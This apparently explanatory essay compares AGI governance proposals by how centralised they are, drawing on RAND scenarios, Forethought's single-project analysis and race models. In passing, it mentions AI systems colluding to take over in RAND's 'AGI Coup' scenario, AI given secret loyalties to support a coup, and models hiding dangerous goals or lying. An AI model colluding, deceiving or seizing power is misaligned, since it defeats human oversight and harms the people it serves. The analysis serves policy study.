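OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If SpaceXAI quadrupled its compute every year and OpenAI's stayed the same, SpaceXAI would catch up in nine months. If OpenAI tripled its compute every year, SpaceXAI would need about 3.6 years, and if OpenAI also quadrupled its compute, SpaceXAI would never catch up. For the same reason, being four months behind the frontier doesn't necessarily mean catching up in four months. A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the same level, and it can stay at four months for years if both sides improve at the same speed.

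## Describing scenarios and policy proposals level by level

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published by the research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight scenarios, which combine centralised or decentralised AGI development with each of four geopolitical outcomes. They drafted scenarios from existing literature, then revised them after discussing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, and don't offer them as predictions.

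| Scenario | RAND's row | Outcome | Who develops AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Decentralised | The US gains power | Companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, China and Japan |
| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | US adversaries gain power | Mainly two states, the US and China |
| The Wild Frontier | Decentralised | Both lose power | States, companies and other groups |
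| The Corked Bottle | Decentralised | Development halts | The US and China, under a treaty that both evade |
| The New '90s | Centralised | The US gains power | US companies under direct government control |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralised | US adversaries gain power | China |
| The AGI Coup | Centralised | Both lose power | A few competing companies, until their AI systems take over |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralised | Development halts | The US, with China behind and considering force |

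### What RAND's centralisation axis measures

An "actor" in these scenarios can be a company, a state, a coalition or a group of AI systems. In The New '90s, small and large American companies build AGI in shared data centres, and the scenario counts as centralised because one government controls them. Cold War 2 counts as decentralised, although two states dominate it. The New '90s might have dozens of leading developers, whereas Cold War 2 would have two if each state ran one national project.

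The AGI Coup is even harder to classify. A few companies race to build AGI, which sounds like decentralised development, but RAND puts the scenario in the centralised row, presumably because the AI systems then collude and act as one coalition. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in selling AGI and building it into society, so the scenario is more about provision than development.

RAND's two rows also mix the number of actors with the size of the lead. In the decentralised row, "multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI", while in the centralised row, "one actor leads". If one of ten developers were a year ahead of the rest, the number of actors would suggest the decentralised row and the lead would suggest the centralised one. Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing have the same two main rivals, but the second is in the centralised row because the United States has pulled ahead.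 Reporting both the number of actors and the lead would be clearer, for example "two states, three months apart" or "two states, two years apart".

Pavel and colleagues warn that their two axes are not fully independent. The degree of centralisation affects which countries gain power, and governments in turn influence centralisation, for example by restricting chip exports. Some technical changes affect both axes. If training became much cheaper, more actors could build powerful AI, and the United States would find it harder to dominate.

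RAND concludes that centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. Interviewees did often call it important, but the scenarios can't show how much it matters, because the researchers built them around it. Many interviewees also thought that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern than one with many. That claim is about the number of systems, which the number of developers doesn't determine.

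In the "halted" outcome, nobody trains a frontier model, so there are no shares to compare and the HHI is undefined. Authority can still be very centralised, because somebody has to enforce the halt. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced systems and create a federal department for AI. If the bill worked, there would be no American superintelligence projects, and one government would decide whether to allow any in future.

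A simpler scheme counts only states, which avoids the shifting definition of an actor. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four phases of competition between the United States and China: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The phases are easy to understand, although CNAS notes that they may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. But they don't cover what happens inside each country, so the United States would be in the same phase whether it had five rival AGI companies or one military project.

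### Five scales for describing a proposal

Policy proposals are easier to compare when each gets a separate rating for firms, governments, systems, provision and control. The ratings below answer five questions:

- **Firms:** how many organisations can train frontier models?
- **Governments:** how far does one government decide what developers train and release?
- **Systems:** how many independently trained base models do people rely on?
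- **Provision:** how many organisations run the models for users?
- **Control:** how many organisations can overrule users by changing or withdrawing a model?

A proposal scores 2 on a scale if one organisation or government has the whole role, 1 if several share it, and 0 if many share it or nobody has it. On the government scale, a proposal also scores 1 if one government has only part of the decision, such as a veto over releases. The control scale leaves out everyday instructions because many people could still give them in most of these proposals.

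The boundary for these ratings is the country or countries that adopt the proposal. A worldwide boundary would make every national project look less centralised. In the earlier example, where Chinese developers had a tenth of the combined compute, merging the five American developers would give a worldwide HHI of 8,200, compared with 10,000 for the United States alone, because the merged project would still have a rival.

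### One American project, or a programme that funds several

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, proposed giving the executive branch the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, so that the programme would have national priority for supplies.

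Neither measure would merge the companies or ban training outside the programme. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had largely left the design to the executive branch. The priority rating might still crowd out some developers, because companies without a government contract could be supplied last if chips were scarce.

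Hastings-Woodhouse analyses the strict version of a single project, in which the US government brings all AGI development under its direct control. She describes this as the extreme end of a range of possible government involvement and takes no position on whether it would be a good idea. She reasonably cites the commission's recommendation as a sign that the government may seek more control, but the commission's plan could go ahead without the project she describes.

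Historical comparisons don't specify a project's design either. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the Apollo programme is a better model because it involved the whole of society, whereas the Manhattan Project was narrowly focused. Kuiken mentions both as examples of the government contracting with industry. If a politician calls only for "a Manhattan Project for AI", we can't tell whether the plan involves one laboratory or twenty.

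"Nationalisation" is similarly ambiguous, because public ownership and central management need not go together. A government that bought all five leading developers could leave them as separate laboratories training rival models. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) shows that nationalisation still has supporters. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both public ownership and central management of AI.

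### A project limited to pre-training

Another proposal, from an online discussion of centralised AGI projects, would centralise only one stage of the work. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. Under this proposal:

1. One project does all the pre-training at the frontier, and nobody else may increase the compute that goes into it.
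2. The project tests its models for catastrophic risks. It also does the post-training needed for that and for its own research, including training agents that do AI research.
3. More than five companies fine-tune the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.
4. Outside monitors make sure that the project does nothing else.

The aim is to end the race between developers without giving one of them all the customers. The project couldn't sell AI services at monopoly prices, or use the profits and its best systems for political lobbying. Its supporter admits that more work is needed to see whether anyone could limit its power this way.

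Under this design, the companies would compete with one another, but all of them would need the same base model. If the project could set its own licence fee, it could still charge a monopoly price, but to the companies rather than the public. The plan therefore needs a rule about fees as well as a ban on selling services.

The project would also keep its research agents, which may be the most important systems. If AI research speeds up sharply, the project could have models far ahead of anything the companies sell. Barring the project from selling products wouldn't prevent that gap. The monitors would have to watch what the project does internally, which is much harder than checking whether it has customers.

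### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed an international project based on Intelsat, the body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat worked. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay such a decision but couldn't block it permanently.

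One private American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat's system and held competitions for the contracts to develop the technology. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, but its governance changed under new agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. A description of Intelsat's centralisation in 1965 would therefore be wrong about who controlled it in 1980.

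Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

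The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules, and governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only countries would have votes, in proportion to their equity. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone and would have a Banzhaf index of 100 per cent on them.

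Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes. How much this restrains the United States depends on which equity counts towards the total.

| Equity that counts towards the total | US share of the votes |
| --- | --- |
| All of it | 52.0% |
| The founders' 67% and the 10% for countries that follow the rules | 67.5% |
| The founders' 67% only | 77.6% |

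If all the equity counts, the United States needs almost 15 percentage points from others to reach two thirds. The other founders have 15 in total, so it would need nearly all of them or some later investors. If only voting countries' equity counts, and private companies buy the whole 23 per cent, the United States has two thirds by itself.

Forethought's main proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same note, omits that condition. The draft also classes limits on the AI's values as a major decision, including any rule against loyalty to a single country. Under some readings of the draft, the United States could remove that rule without any ally's support.

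The physical safeguards would then matter more than the votes. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse to let other countries switch off all the data centres. As a fallback, it proposes that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If each founder owned the chips located in its territory, the United States would still have half the compute after breaking the agreement.

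Whether Forethought's project is the more centralised option depends on which alternative it is compared with. Forethought describes it as more centralised than regulated private enterprise, but says it would restrain any one country more than a US-only project would. Both claims are correct, since the first concerns the number of developers and the second the number of governments. Some of the RAND interviewees favoured another international design, a single multilateral body like the physics laboratory CERN. Others preferred the United States to keep the lead with a few trusted partners.

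Adding governments to the project spreads power within it but can concentrate power in the world as a whole. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that countries outside a single-government project might restrain it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A coalition that included the main chip-making countries would be harder to restrain.

### Licensed developers and open weights

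A licensing system would leave development to private companies but require official permission for some of what they do. The nearest current example is the draft bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let federal officials block unsafe models. This power is weaker than full licensing, which could require permission before training begins.

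The draft would also override state AI laws, presumably including California's law on frontier developers. This would centralise regulation even if the number of developers stayed the same, because companies would answer only to the federal government instead of also answering to several state governments.

The number of licences could matter more than the existence of a licensing system. Granting only one would in effect create a single project, while approving every applicant would leave the industry much as it was. The ratings below assume that several companies qualify.

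Under unrestricted open weights, anyone may publish a model and anyone may run it. This spreads provision and control very widely but spreads development much less. A company that downloads a model can adapt it, but still needs a huge amount of compute to train a better one from scratch.

Open weights might also strengthen the country that publishes the best ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models and manufacturing dominance reinforce each other, because the models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI cheaply. If so, provision could become less centralised while industrial power became more concentrated in China.

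### The proposals side by side

The table applies the five scales to each proposal. An asterisk marks a judgement, meaning an entry that the design doesn't settle.

| Proposal | Firms | Governments | Systems | Provision | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US funding programme (the commission's plan) | Several: 1* | One, as funder: 1* | Several: 1* | Several: 1* | Several: 1* |
| Single US project under direct control | One: 2 | One: 2 | One: 2* | One: 2* | One: 2 |
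| US pre-training project | One: 2 | One: 2* | One: 2* | More than five: 1 | Several: 1* |
| Intelsat for AGI | One: 2* | Several: 1* | One: 2* | One: 2* | Several: 1* |
| Licensed private developers | Several: 1* | One, with a veto: 1* | Several: 1* | Several: 1* | One: 2* |
| Unrestricted open weights | Several: 1* | None: 0 | Several: 1* | Many: 0 | Nobody: 0 |

**Firms.** Intelsat for AGI scores 2 because one body would decide who trains frontier models. But that body might hire several companies, and the draft treaty would let members train models using more than 10²⁷ operations with the project's approval. The funding programme scores 1, assuming several companies win contracts. Open weights score 1 because few organisations can afford frontier training, regardless of what the law allows.

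**Governments.** The funding programme scores 1 because contracts and priority for supplies bring influence, but the companies could still refuse the money. The pre-training proposal doesn't specify who would run the project. Its score of 2 assumes the US government would, and it would fall to 1 if several Western governments shared the job. Intelsat for AGI scores 1 because six founders must agree to major decisions. Without that rule, 2 would often be more accurate. Licensing scores 1 because officials could stop a release but the companies would choose what to train.

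**Systems.** None of the designs specifies the number of base models. The three single projects score 2 on the assumption that none of them would pay to train several frontier models from scratch. That could be wrong, since a project might want rival models for the same reason Hastings-Woodhouse's plan has separate safety teams. The other proposals score 1 because several developers would presumably keep training their own base models.

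**Provision.** The single US project scores 2, assuming it would run its models itself. Intelsat for AGI also scores 2 because it would own its models and sell access to them. Its members could vote to give the commercial rights to several companies, which would reduce the score to 1. The funding programme and licensing each score 1 because they would leave the current mix of developers and cloud companies in place.

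**Control.** In the pre-training project, each company could cut off its own customers, and the project could refuse to supply later models, so several organisations would have some power over users. Intelsat for AGI scores 1 because every founder's leaders could use the kill switches. The funding programme scores 1 because each supplier would keep control of its own models. Licensing scores 2 if the regulator can withdraw a model that people already use, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. It scores 1 if the regulator can only block a model before launch.

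Whoever has the power to overrule users may also choose the AI's values, and the scales don't measure how that person or group decides. In its work on world government, Forethought expects a project's governing board to have the final say over its AGI's goals. In a private company, it expects the AGI to follow either the chief executive or whatever rules govern the company. The previous section's scoring of formal authority is better suited to showing these differences.

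The funding programme, the single US project, the pre-training project and Intelsat for AGI all involve a large central effort, so people could reasonably call all four "centralised". But the funding programme differs from the single US project on all five scales, and from each of the other two on three scales. It is closest to licensed private development, from which it differs only on control. The commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme therefore looks more like a regulated private industry than like the secret wartime project it is named after.

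### Why one score would mislead

It is tempting to average the five ratings and rank the proposals, but the ranking can then depend on weights that nobody has justified. A weighted average multiplies each rating by the importance of its scale and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x is a rating, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The US pre-training project and Intelsat for AGI both average 1.6 if all five scales count equally. Someone who fears that a government will misuse AI might give 40 per cent of the weight to the government scale, while someone who fears a commercial monopoly might give that share to the provision scale.

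| Weights | US pre-training project | Intelsat for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% for each scale | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 40% for governments, 15% for each other scale | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| 40% for provision, 15% for each other scale | 1.45 | 1.70 |

The order reverses although neither proposal has changed. The two projects have the same ratings for firms, systems and control, so those cancel out:

difference in score = weight on governments − weight on provision

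The averages therefore reflect only which of those two scales the analyst cares about more. The size of each step is arbitrary too. Going from one supplier to three counts as much as going from three to a thousand, although a first competitor may matter far more to customers than a thousandth.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the scales are weighted. If one proposal scores at least as high as another on every scale, and higher on at least one, its average is higher under any positive weights. By this test, the single US project is the most centralised proposal in the table and open weights the least. Of the 15 pairs among the six proposals, 12 keep the same order under any positive weights.

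The other three pairs are drawn from the pre-training project, Intelsat for AGI and licensed private developers. If control gets 60 per cent of the weight and each other scale gets 10 per cent, licensing scores 1.6 and both single projects score 1.3. Several competing companies then look more centralised than one project, because one regulator could withdraw all their models. That result depends on a single judgement in the table, that the regulator has this power. If it could only block models before launch, both projects would rank above licensing whatever the weights, so finding out what the law allows would be more useful than arguing about how much control should count.

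## Testing claims that one path is safer

A claim that a proposal is safe has to explain how merging or separating projects would change what people do, not just how centralised the proposal is. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar attempt this for a proposal to replace the West's competing AGI developers with a single project.

The essay defines centralising narrowly, as one project doing all the West's pre-training, either because existing projects have merged or because all but the leader have shut down. "Western" mostly means American, since the essay assumes that AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter. Rules that make several companies seek permission for large training runs don't count as centralising. A commenter objected that regulation strict enough to stop a race would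 amount to centralisation, because one authority would decide who trains what. The disagreement is about whether to count developers or decision-makers, since such regulation would leave several firms but only one final authority.

### Racing, power and theft

Davidson and Hadshar consider how a single project could affect safety through racing, concentration of power and information security. They consider the first two at more than one level.

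| Channel | Level | Likely effect of one Western project | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing within the West | Firms | Less racing | Whether regulation would have slowed the companies anyway |
| Racing with China | Governments | Unclear | Whether the American lead grows or shrinks |
| Power: access to advanced AI | Provision | Less access | Whether rules make the project share its models |
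| Power: ties to the US government | Governments and control | Closer ties | How well checks on the project work |
| Information security | Organisations that hold weights | Unclear | Whether better defences outweigh more determined attacks |

A project racing its competitors may neglect safety, or refuse to pause when its AI is passing human level and safety work is most valuable. A single Western project would have no Western competitor, although teams inside it might still race. The safety benefit of having a single project could be small if regulation would otherwise have slowed the companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies may scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can recognise them.

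That last mechanism probably works better for some dangers than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make companies invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes. Customers notice when an assistant deletes their files, but they wouldn't notice if a model behaved well in everyday use while hiding a dangerous goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace. Even visible faults may not drive customers away. The same commenter later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people used them anyway because they were more capable. One of the essay's authors agreed that this weakened the case for relying on competition.

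The effect of centralisation on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, so pooling America's chips might reduce racing by speeding up American development. But China could respond by centralising too, and might do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy or Chinese interference, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could also slow the American project. And politicians who had created a project to beat China might find it hard to pause, however large their lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a US national project could draw China into an arms race, but that a later halt within the United States might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate.

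The argument that a bigger lead reduces racing covers only the country in front, but it needs to cover the country behind as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind had a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development. A longer American lead could therefore make the United States more careful and China less so, though people playing a simple game are weak evidence about governments.

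Centralisation more clearly increases the risk that a small group seizes power. A single project would face no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no competitive pressure to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, because the president's limited attention to AI would all go to one project. These conditions would make it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties or to reserve the most capable ones for a coup. Rules could require the project to share its models with other companies, as under the pre-training proposal. But officials can repeal rules, whereas a company with competitors risks losing customers if it stops selling its best models.

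Even here, whether centralising concentrates power can depend on the area being measured. If separate companies would have put the United States far enough ahead to dominate the world, and a slower central project let China keep up, centralising would concentrate power within the West but disperse it worldwide. Davidson and Hadshar mention this case in a footnote and put little weight on it.

### Is one project easier to secure?

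The best-supported reply to Davidson and Hadshar concerns the theft of weights. Several projects have several sets of defences, and a thief may need to defeat only the weakest. If an attacker has a chance q of robbing each of n projects, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A commenter put q, the attacker's chance of success against any one project, at 50 per cent. The attacker would then have an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one of three projects. If dividing the effort among three targets lowers q to 33 per cent, the combined chance is still about 70 per cent. Each of the three would have to hold q down to about 21 per cent for them to be as safe together as the single project.

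The calculation exaggerates the difference if the three projects share the same software, because thieves could then get into all three through one flaw, or into none. It also treats the three thefts as equally harmful, although stealing the second-best model may do less harm than stealing the best. A single project may also have no less to defend than three separate ones. Three laboratories with 100 staff each might become one project with 1,000, since a government that centralises AI development to beat China would probably also spend more on it. That project would have fewer security systems but more people who could leak secrets.

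The other answer is that several projects need only be secure enough. One author expects the US government could provide very strong security to between two and five projects. If that reduced q to 2 per cent, three projects would have a combined risk of about 6 per cent, and the gap between one project and three would shrink from 37.5 percentage points to about four.

Another commenter argued for comparing projects at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. The commenter reasoned that a model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so better defences should mean less theft. The authors replied that the decision to centralise would persuade China that AGI was decisive, and China would then try harder to steal it. The security argument is therefore stronger against criminals and small states, whose efforts might not change much, than against China,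 the country that a single American project is most likely to provoke.

### The verdict, and how it could be wrong

Forethought's overall conclusion is that the effect of centralising is "very unclear". The authors' best guess is that it is "probably net bad", because they expect the extra concentration of power to outweigh modest benefits elsewhere. They list seven ways in which this guess could be wrong:

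- Only a single project might be secure enough.
- Regulation might fail to reduce racing among Western companies.
- China might be unable to speed up much, so that centralising would lengthen the American lead.
- Somebody might design a single project that sells its services widely and can't easily support a coup.
- AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons might be likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
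- Politics might permit a very good single project, or only bad versions of several.
- Centralisation might be inevitable.

The point about takeover probably explains much of the disagreement. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of takeover by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 8 per cent should oppose the project, because it would cut that risk by only two points. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent should support the project, because the cut would be ten points, even if the two agree on everything else about it.

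The claim that centralisation is inevitable is much stronger than the usual arguments for it support. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but a second project can survive if revenues are more than twice the cost of training. A developer whose AI improves itself could gain a decisive lead, but a government could require it to sell cheap access or share the weights of slightly older models. Officials can also work closely with several companies through defence contracts.

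The question about regulation remained open in 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limits on speed, so it is much weaker than the regulation that would make several competing projects comparable to one cautious project.

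Davidson and Hadshar argue that the choice between one project and several seems to matter much less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. They give no measurements, but Gan's model of competing laboratories provides a rough test of the claim. In the model, faster research brings a commercial prize sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
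| --- | --- |
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a binding limit on research | 6% |

Going from two racing laboratories to five adds 28 points, while putting three laboratories under a common limit removes 69. The model therefore supports the claim about differences within each category, at least for speed. But the 75 per cent is an assumption. If it were 25 per cent, the common limit would reduce the risk to about 4 per cent, a gap of only 21 points.

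With only one laboratory, Gan's formula gives the same speed as the common limit, because a lone developer has no rivals to beat and bears all the risk it creates. A single project and several well-regulated ones therefore score the same on this measure, and the choice between them depends on factors the model omits, including coups and Chinese competition.

The paper adds that good versions of the two arrangements probably go together, since both require a competent US government. It would therefore be unfair to compare an ideal national project with the present industry, or ideal regulation with a project run by careless officials. The category "several projects" is also too broad, since one of the paper's authors later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

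### One bad project or one good one

Another reply compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance of at least one misaligned system even if no project skimps on safety. The commenter who made this argument thought one misaligned system could be disastrous, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them.

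One author replied that a single good project might save the rest, either by finding an alignment method that others copy or by producing convincing evidence that standard training is dangerous. The example compared one project that has a two-in-five chance of success with five projects of which two succeed.

The two views lead to opposite answers from the same odds. If each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned system:

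| What decides the outcome | One project fails | Five projects fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One misaligned system is enough for disaster | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99% |
| One aligned system is enough to prevent it | 60% | 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% |

Both calculations are valid only if the projects are independent. If all five use the same flawed method, the risk is 60 per cent in either case, regardless of the number of projects.

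The critic doubted that a company would give a valuable alignment method to its competitors. The author thought the optimistic view fits current AI and the next few years better, but might fail once AI can design weapons that no defence can stop. If so, the safest number of projects could fall as AI improves, and anyone making a claim about that number needs to give the date it applies to.

### A model of the race

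Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about racing into a simple mathematical model:

1. There are n teams. Each has a skill level, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions cost speed.
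4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
6. Every team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

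The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

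With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving enmity improves safety as much as halving the number of teams.

The answer changes if teams know more. Armstrong and colleagues also analyse teams that know only their own skill and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at maximum enmity, first for two teams and then for five.

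| Value of skill (µ) | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| 4 | 0%, 20% | 8%, 33% | 23%, 45% |
| 10 | 0%, 0% | 1.3%, 0.5% | 10%, 22% |

Risk falls as skill becomes more important, because a team gains less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases risk, but it reduces risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only low-skilled teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be low-skilled than the best of two. When teams know everyone's skill, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is more likely when there are more teams.

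More information never makes anyone safer in this table, although at lower enmity public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

Chinese centralisation also matters in the model. Suppose nine American and Chinese companies have an enmity of 0.2 towards one another. If each country merges its companies into a national project, the number of teams falls to two, but enmity might rise to 1. With µ = 1 and no information about skill, the chance of disaster would then rise from 44 to 50 per cent. Having fewer teams would reduce the risk only if the merger didn't also make them much more hostile.

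### What the race model leaves out

The model can't show that a single project would be careful, because this is built into its assumptions. In the model, a single team has nobody to beat, so it chooses total safety and the risk is zero. A real project might still rush because of overconfidence or a political deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo does.

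The model also ends when the first AI appears, so it can't be used to test whether one aligned system could protect people from later misaligned ones. Any AI that does what its makers want counts as a success in it, even if they are planning a coup. In the model, teams can't steal from one another, no regulator punishes recklessness, merging teams doesn't combine their skills, and a low chance of winning doesn't discourage anyone from entering.

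Each team also chooses its safety level only once, which affects the result that transparency can hurt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, each firm can find it worthwhile to slow down without government intervention. If it is low, they race. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its competitor notices. Transparency therefore helps when firms can watch and respond to each other.

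In another recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. Mergers can improve welfare under some conditions, but the model does not show that a single project is always safest.

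### Policies with opposite effects at different levels

A policy can disperse AI development at one level while concentrating it at another. The effects in this table are possible, but none is certain.

| Policy | What it can disperse | What it can concentrate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on chips | Compute among firms, if small developers buy the chips that can't go abroad | Compute among countries |
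| Breaking up a large developer | Ownership among firms | Ability to train at the frontier |
| Publishing weights | Provision and control | Use of base-model families, if most products adopt the same free model |
| Costly licensing | Development among countries, if developers move abroad | Development among firms in the licensing country |

A break-up can reduce the number of frontier developers. Suppose three companies have 40, 30 and 30 units of compute, and training a frontier model takes 25. Splitting the largest into two companies with 20 units each lowers the HHI from 3,400 to 2,600, but it also reduces the number of companies that can train a frontier model from three to two.

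Open release can also slow racing, under demanding conditions. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every finding about capabilities slow down as much as they would under a common limit, because none can get ahead. Publishing the weights of a finished model discloses much less. The developer keeps its head start and its unpublished research, and foreign competitors can use whatever it releases.

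Licensing tends to favour large companies because part of the cost is fixed. A licence that costs $50 million takes half of a $100 million budget but only 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion one. Critics already warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms, as Fudenberg and Koh note. A regulator could reduce large companies' advantage by charging small developers less or licensing only the largest training runs.

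Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Three American firms have 30, 20 and 10, and two Chinese firms have 24 and 16. The United States then restricts exports, which leaves the Chinese firms with 6 and 4. Total production stays the same, so American buyers get the 30 units the Chinese firms lose.

| Situation | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the controls | 2,232 | 5,200 |
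| Thirty small American developers get one unit each | 1,482 | 8,200 |
| The same, and China merges its two firms | 1,530 | 8,200 |
| The largest American firm buys all 30 units, and China's firms stay separate | 4,152 | 8,200 |

The controls alone don't determine how concentration changes, because that also depends on who buys the chips. If small developers get them, compute becomes less concentrated among firms but more concentrated among countries. Whether someone welcomes that change could depend on whether they worry more about a corporate monopoly or about one country's dominance. If the largest firm buys all the chips, compute becomes more concentrated at both levels.

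China's response hardly changes the index by firm, because its two firms have so little compute left. An analyst who followed only the index would therefore miss that the response halves the number of Chinese organisations that decide what to train, and that it might create the state project American officials fear most.

### A checklist for safety claims

1. **Does the claim use the same level on both sides?** "One national project is safer than thousands of AI agents" compares a developer with running copies of models. The project might run thousands of agents itself.

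2. **What is the boundary?** A single Western project is one of one within the West, but one of at least two if China has its own. An argument that assumes nobody is left to race against works only if the boundary includes every serious competitor.

3. **What is the mechanism?** The claim should say who would act differently, and why. "One project would be safer because it could delay a release without losing customers to a competitor" names something that an analyst can check. "Decentralisation is more resilient" doesn't, until somebody says which failure the other projects would survive.

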